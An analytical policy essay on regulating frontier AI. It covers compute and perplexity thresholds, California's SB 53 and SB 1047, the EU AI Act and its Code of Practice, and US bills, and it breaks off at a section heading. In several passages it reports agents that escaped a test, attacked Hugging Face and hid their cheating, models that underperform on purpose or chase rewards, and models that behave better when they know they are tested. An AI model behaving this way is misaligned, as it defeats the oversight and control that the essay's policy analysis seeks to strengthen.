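A government that relies on triggers also needs the right to see test results, and to run the tests itself if the developer doesn't. There is no standard outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

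The trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Freely downloadable models have been catching up with the hacking skills of closed ones within months. If hospitals need a year to repair their systems, a warning that comes when the first closed model can attack those systems is too late. Officials should set the trigger at a weaker ability, based on how long the response takes. Even then, the trigger will miss any danger nobody thought to test for, so incident reports and whistleblowers remain necessary.

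Triggers can also show who is arguing in good faith. Transformer suggests that people who call for evidence-based rules should say what evidence would persuade them to act, and that anyone who refuses may simply want no rules. It is fair to ask the same of people who want strict rules now. Someone who supports restricting a model because it might help people make biological weapons should be able to name a result that would justify lifting the restrictions, such as a laboratory trial in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine.

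## Choosing which models a law covers

A testing duty or an if-then commitment binds only the developers and models that a law covers, so lawmakers have to decide which ones to include. They would like to base that decision on danger, but nobody can measure danger directly, because it depends on much more than the model. Developers also need to know whether a law applies to them, preferably before they spend money on a model, and courts need to be able to tell whether they broke it. Lawmakers therefore choose something measurable that tends to go with danger. The main options are training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's tested abilities, its number of users, and a definition in words.

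### The compute lines in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the risks unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach.

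American and Korean lawmakers set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that figure, and so do the rules under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, used it too. According to Tech Policy Press, the same figure appears in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 bill in Congress.

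Crossing the EU's threshold starts a discussion between the developer and the Commission. In California, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is exempt from the duties on frontier models, so a badly chosen threshold does more harm there.

### Working out a model's compute

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

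The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them the formula should count only the parameters in use.

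Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. Its developer can calculate the training compute before training starts, and an official can check the figure against the hardware. With 20,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training run should take about 52 days. A company that reports a much smaller total after keeping those chips busy for six months would need to explain the discrepancy.

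As the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach a given level of capability with less compute over time. If training efficiency tripled each year, to use an illustrative rate, a developer could match the example model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's threshold. Legislators would then have to divide their threshold by three every year to keep covering the same capability.

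Companies also tend to spend more on training over time, which pushes more models over a fixed threshold. The threshold may therefore become too low if lawmakers wanted to cover only the handful of strongest models. If they wanted to cover every model that can help with a serious cyberattack, it becomes too high, because developers can build such models with less and less compute.

### What the count leaves out

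After pretraining, the main stage of training, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made little progress for some time in scaling up pretraining beyond GPT-4. They instead added large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. California's compute count includes this later training, but the total is a poor measure of how much the later stage changed the model. Tech Policy Press points out that some post-training steps need little compute and can still greatly change what a model can do.

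The count also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, although AISI's hacking tests showed that the best models can complete much longer tasks when they are allowed to use more tokens. Answering takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an attempt of 50 million tokens by the example model would use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is around a millionth of its training compute, so adding it to the count would barely change the total.

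In December 2026 Anthropic showed that training compute had become a poor guide to a model's ability. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. He also said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the FLOP figure includes post-training. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably still exceeded the threshold.

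Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models are above either threshold today, because the leading labs usually keep training compute secret. Legislators debating whether to move a threshold therefore have to guess how many models the change would affect. They could easily fix this by requiring developers to report training compute to a regulator in confidence.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for international agreements. backslashN notes that many proposals rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that a dangerous model would need. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, more organisations can train one on unmonitored clusters.

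### The case for keeping a compute line

A compute threshold is easier to check in advance than any of the other lines, because compute depends on expensive hardware and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Tech Policy Press calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and compares it with export controls. For decades American officials have published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger a review but kept their assessment methods secret.

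A threshold for deciding which models a law covers can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because no official looks at it, while the developer of a harmless model only has to fill in a form and run some tests it should probably run anyway. This favours a low threshold with light duties at first, and heavier duties only for models that turn out to have worrying abilities.

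Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company deserves less suspicion than usual when it asks for a rule that would cover more of its own models, but Anthropic can easily afford to comply and can't see its rivals' figures.

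Developers can avoid any fixed compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it or splitting the work. A threshold is also a poor way to judge a company that does its research in many small runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run, because algorithms are improving quickly and AI research is becoming more productive. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for that research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

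### Revenue, spending and users

A law can avoid this problem by covering companies instead of single models. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants already check revenue, and the threshold protects universities and start-ups from costs that only a large firm can absorb.

But a revenue threshold mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply. It misses a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale, however capable its models are. A threshold based on annual spending on AI research and computing would cover that laboratory, along with any company that spreads its compute over thousands of small runs. A threshold based on the cost of training a single model, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, would still miss a company whose runs each cost less than that. Any fixed sum will also go out of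 date faster than a fixed number of FLOP. Better software makes both outdated, but each dollar also buys more computation over time.

Counting users makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. The AI Act treats availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a model has a high impact on the market. But a user count is useless for a model that has no customers yet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. In December Anthropic revealed three unreleased internal models. The strongest scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while its best public model scored 179.4. Also, nobody can reliably count the users of a model whose weights are free to download.

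### Tested ability

A threshold based on what a model can do most closely matches how dangerous the model is. It would cover a model that is cheap to train but good at hacking, and leave out a huge model that is good only at translation. The American government chose this approach in the June order, which uses a classified test of hacking ability to select the models the government reviews.

If a law covers models based on their abilities, officials cannot tell whether it covers a model until someone has built it, and they would have to test every model to find out. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a model may deliberately underperform. Officials therefore need some easier measure to decide which models to test.

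Secrecy also creates an avoidable problem, because developers need to know which abilities trigger a review, how much evidence is enough and who decides. Tech Policy Press recommends that the government publish all of this and keep only the technical details of the tests secret. That seems right, because a developer gains little from knowing that the government tests for automated hacking if the test questions stay secret.

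Tested ability and compute are also limited because they usually describe one model at a time, while the Hugging Face break-in involved many agents. Tech Policy Press argues that danger increasingly comes from how models work together, including which tools they can use and which permissions they pass to each other. It would make those who assemble such systems responsible for them, along with those who trained the models.

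### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued in public about another possible yardstick, how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. The pretraining loss is the average of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of that loss, so a loss of 0, meaning perfect prediction, gives a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for its newest released model. In perplexity that is a fall from about 2.7 to 2.1, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure of the next token as somebody choosing between 2.7 equally likely ones.

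On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed basing shared limits on them. He argued that benchmarks become too easy within a few years, while prediction loss has remained informative since GPT-2 and can give early warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could reason productively step by step, and strong hacking and mathematical abilities appeared below 0.8. Nobody knew beforehand at what loss these abilities would emerge. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

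He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". They want to use it alongside other evaluations.

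Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, praised loss as a research tool and gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

His first reason is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. These are four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

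| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the same loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The examples also come from a period when most progress came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, so loss may be more informative now. But METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the capabilities index had not sped up comparably.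 A legal limit would need a way to convert a loss figure into a level of ability, and nobody can do that yet.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. Near the end of pretraining, a developer could change how quickly the model learns or add a second training goal. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost no money. To lower its score on an index of finished abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. I think this is the most damaging objection to a legal limit based on loss, because companies are most likely to dodge a rule when they lose little by doing so.

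His last argument is that companies unable to improve pretraining under the limit would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

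That evidence is thin. Kaplan acknowledges that it is preliminary and that Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the testers. Stronger pretraining also has a danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models can improve as well. The figures don't show which danger is greater, but they do make a limit on pretraining alone look unwise.

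Regulators would also struggle to compare models from different companies. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable because the companies use different test text, and OpenAI's is its own internal code. The models also divide text into tokens differently. A government could score every model on the same secret text and calculate the loss per character instead of per token, but models trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

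Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI also wants other evaluations, so the companies mainly disagree about how much weight to give loss. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought loss was a better guide than compute because it reflects gains in efficiency. A government would probably be sensible to require developers to report loss. Officials could then collect the figures for a few years and find out whether they predict anything before giving them legal force.

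### Definitions in words

A law can define the models it covers by describing the danger in words. In November Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, renewed his call to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Many people fear AI that humans cannot control, but a developer cannot easily check whether a planned model would fit that description. If the only way to prove that it does is for people to lose control of it, the definition applies too late.

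President Trump also ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and told officials to propose a federal definition of the new term. According to Eastern Eye, the reason given in the order is that today's frontier systems have moved beyond what people traditionally understood as AI. The president's term therefore covers products already on sale, while Casar and Sanders use almost the same word for something they want to prevent. If Congress combined their ban with a definition based on the president's usage, it could outlaw models that businesses use every day.

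Officials usually end up adding a numerical threshold to a verbal definition. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality". Companies could not tell what that meant, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggested, as a rough indication, that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video.

### Who can move the line

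The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year but can't make them, so the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt Anthropic's lower figure.

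The American agencies that run the classified test can change their threshold whenever they like. This suits a fast-moving technology, but developers cannot plan around a threshold that may change at any time. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials changed the threshold because models had changed or because a company complained.

A legislature could get much of the same speed in public by writing a schedule for lowering the threshold into the law. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that fell by two thirds every year would reach 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and every developer would know the date in advance. The rate would be a guess, and if efficiency gains slowed down, the law would start to cover harmless models. The regulator would therefore need the power to halt the schedule, if it published its reasons, and to exempt individual models as the EU does.

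## Turning safety research into legal duties

Once legislators decide which models a law covers, they have to say what the developers must do. A legal duty has to specify who must act, what they must do, by when, and what happens if they don't. Safety researchers rarely write in that form. They publish test results, warnings and methods that work some of the time, and a lot can go wrong in turning these into clauses that a court will enforce.

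### Five ways research gets lost

Some laws require things that no method can deliver or check. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared wording like this from the EU, the US and China with the research of the time. Nobody had built evaluations for many kinds of risk, and researchers doubted that the tests available for others captured the danger. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission about very large training runs, but officials had no method for detecting a developer that failed to report one.

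Even a solid finding leaves legislators to decide what to require. Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time. In response, a legislator could cap that success rate, require developers to run the same kind of test, or only require them to publish the result. A cap would need a legal definition of a skilled attacker and a number that somebody can defend in court, and researchers seldom supply either.

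An agency may also lack the legal power to act on what it knows. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that American agencies would need a new act of Congress before they could license AI models, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of that importance. The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits regulation. It probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval scheme for releases if companies can challenge a refusal. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public. Mark and Scher both work for organisations that worry about AI catastrophe, but they acknowledge these obstacles and add that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

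Companies also challenge much milder laws. California's AB 2013 only makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law exposes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, thinks companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. In March 2026, a judge refused to block AB 2013 because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries.

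Technical standards can also arrive too late. The AI Act leaves the engineering details of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to European standards bodies, which missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Postponing made sense because companies could not have known what to build. Legislators made a mistake by setting the original date without knowing how long the engineers would need. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. The EU could move faster on this ban because it does not depend on a long technical standard.

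Finally, legislators can bargain away a measure they understand. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits to placate SB 53's opponents, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so better technical advice would not have kept them in the bill.

### SB 1047 and the promise nobody could keep

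SB 53 grew out of a more ambitious bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

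An earlier draft would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm, which no developer can honestly promise with present methods. In August 2024 legislators changed the wording to "reasonable care", a test that judges know from negligence cases. This was an improvement because a developer can show what precautions it took, and a court can compare them with those its rivals took.

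Other amendments made the law harder to enforce. Legislators dropped a proposed state division to oversee developers, keeping only a board. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before anyone was harmed. The attorney general's lawyers would have had to judge the companies' safety plans without a technical agency to advise them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute has since strengthened this objection. But a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on large companies, so the threshold is unlikely to have been his deciding reason. A more telling difference is that SB 1047 could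 have stopped a model's release, which SB 53 cannot do.

### What became of the experts' advice

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their June 2025 report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, took no position on any bill. It set out principles, and SB 53 "adopts key elements" of them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). This is how the main measures fared:

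| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Experts' report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | More openness about safety practices | Write, publish and follow one |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit from 2026 | Yes, with legal protection for researchers | Only a description of any outside role |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
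| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who handle serious safety risks |
| Full shutdown ability | Yes | No recommendation | No |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No recommendation | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeats | No recommendation | $1 million per violation |

The most important loss was outside assessment, which the experts had wanted as a check on what companies disclosed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions it twice, both times as something to disclose. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its published report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none could apparently say so and comply. Within a year, the planned start of mandatory audits moved from 2026 in SB 1047 to 2030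 in an early version of SB 53, and then legislators dropped the requirement.

Other, less visible cuts raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly analysis. An earlier committee amendment, which drew on the experts' report, would have made developers disclose when a model crossed one of their own danger limits, according to another California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, they must instead summarise their risk assessments and the results, which leaves more room for vague wording.

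In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, local reporter Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The think tank Brookings interprets it more kindly, as California's choice to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules. This strategy is reasonable, but it works only if the evidence reaches people who can use it.

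### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers publish their safety frameworks, but the public cannot see most of their other filings. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and are exempt from public-records requests. Legislators may see them, though perhaps with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The first anonymised summary of the reports is due in 2027. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

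The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the framework's High level for cyber risk, and the framework calls for protection against models that deceive their developer or hide what they can do. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. An official enforcing SB 53 would need to know enough about model safety to judge which interpretation made technical sense.

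Then came the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

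OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, but there are no reports of physical injury or of damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Some agents hid their cheating, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report, but its lawyers could plausibly argue that it did not. Researchers want to hear about loss of control while it is still harmless, because early cases may warn of worse ones, but the duty that the law's drafters based on this concern mostly begins only after somebody is hurt.

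In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to tighten security throughout development (Fortune, 2026). The request was partly self-interested, since OpenAI's rivals would have to bear the same costs, but the change would close the gap that the break-in exposed.

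When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, he used laws older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the two claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. A breach of SB 53 could still help the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices.

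Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only fines when a developer breaks its framework. Under the older laws, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which matters far more than the $2,500 per violation he is seeking. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 per defendant, though it could count differently. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

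SB 53 is even less useful to private groups, because only the attorney general can sue for its fines. When four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, they relied on the competition law (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### The EU's short duties and long Code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. It specifies very little about which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or how fast to report.

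The legislators left those questions to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. Bengio led the group on reducing risks from the most powerful models. The Code was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to write a safety framework, much as they do in California, but the Code is far more specific about what the framework must cover. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. These exceptions could become loopholes, but officials can at least ask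 a company to show that it looked for evaluators.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, companies that sign get a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to prove their compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code went beyond the Act.

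A code is a sensible way to turn research into duties because experts can update it without amending the law. But it depends on companies' cooperation. If a company refuses to sign, the AI Office can rely only on the Act's brief wording and its own ability to argue what the state of the art requires.

### What the AI Office has enforced

The duties had no penalties in their first year. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's $1 million limit is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company its main duties cover.

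The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Some requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and others covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and it would need more to evaluate models across the industry.

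The office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their escaped agents. It had not opened formal proceedings by early December, but Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January.

The companies have a serious legal defence. Some lawyers say the Act covers only models on the market, and the agents were taking part in internal tests, some with an unreleased model. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that interpretation, the Act would apply to a test only after containment had failed. The Commission may also argue that the companies assessed their risks badly during internal research. California's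 SB 53 handles this better because it requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that models get round oversight.

### Three kinds of duty

These laws use three kinds of duty, and the state needs a different sort of skill for each.

SB 53 and the Code mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state needs little technical skill to pass such a law, since the companies write the frameworks, but it needs more to enforce it, because someone has to notice when a company stops following its framework. The duty also gives cautious companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since precise promises make them easier to sue. A law can counter this by setting minimum content for the frameworks, as the Code tries to do.

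A fixed technical requirement tells every developer to do the same specific thing. SB 1047's full shutdown requirement was one example, and the EU's rule that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks, in force since August 2026, is another. The state needs technical skill before it sets such a requirement, to choose something that works and that developers can build. Checking compliance is then fairly easy. For example, an inspector can ask the company to shut the model down and watch. But officials may write a poor method into law, or demand one that does not exist. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues found no robust way to stop language models from revealing personal data in their training text, so developers could not have obeyed a law demanding complete protection.

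Fixed requirements therefore suit the routine parts of AI safety, where engineers already know what works. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, which requires reactors to have features that prevent accidents. For AI they propose air-gapping, or keeping a system physically disconnected from other networks. A rule that developers must test hacking agents on air-gapped machines would be easy to write and check, and it would have addressed the direct cause of the Hugging Face break-in.

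The most demanding duty makes a developer prove to a regulator that its model is safe before going ahead. American regulators already require this in other fields. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then its production, and nuclear companies need a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. The main advantage is that uncertainty counts against the company, which is best able to reduce it. But the regulator has to judge every case, often under pressure from a waiting company. It also needs a test for "safe enough", which is hard to write without numerical assurances. A regulator that cannot assess the evidence itself will probably trust the applicant.

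### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

This happened to the FAA, which has far more experience than any AI regulator. For decades the agency has let manufacturers' own employees carry out many of its certification checks. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update to an aircraft that the FAA had already approved, which spared airlines expensive pilot training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

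During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the aircraft's tail surface than its original safety analysis had described, and key FAA officials did not know. The FAA had also delegated the assessment of the system to Boeing. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020, a House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

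The Boeing case is a warning about safety frameworks because the regulator was relying on a document that no longer described the product. SB 53 has a similar weakness. A developer must publish a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer in a hurry has the same reason Boeing had to call a change small.

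The case also shows a risk in making companies prove safety. The FAA's power to refuse approval did not help, because nobody outside Boeing was checking the part that mattered. A new AI regulator with a small staff and a queue of models would be under even more pressure to delegate safety checks to the companies.

Delegation can still work. No agency could inspect every component of an aircraft, yet commercial flying is very safe. The regulator should delegate routine checks, do the new and dangerous ones itself, and re-examine anything the company changes late. For a frontier model, it should run its own tests for hacking, help with biological weapons, and attempts to evade monitoring. A plain technical rule might also have helped Boeing's passengers. Inspectors could easily have checked compliance with a ban on automatic controls that override pilots based on a single sensor.

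### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is closest to the framework approach. It also lets officials block a model as a last resort. The Act requires the least of officials at first, but the first time they block a model without a published standard to cite, they will have to defend the decision in court with their own test results.

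Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would have a duty to prove safety, and the regulator would need enough good testers from the day the law took effect. A regulator with a staff the size of CAISI's would either delay releases or repeat the FAA's mistake.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help officials see more than companies choose to show them. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability requires little expertise from regulators because courts judge the case afterwards, and it would suit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim is easy to identify. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.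 This is a fixed technical requirement, and there is no agreed way to measure that growth, as the dispute over perplexity shows.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Models could change a great deal in that time, as AISI's hacking tests showed. A new regulator needs time to hire people and build tests, so some delay is reasonable for duties that depend on its judgement. But companies could start reporting incidents and giving government testers access much sooner. California's reporting duty took effect three months after Newsom signed the law.

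## Deciding in a hurry: the Fable 5 order of June 2026

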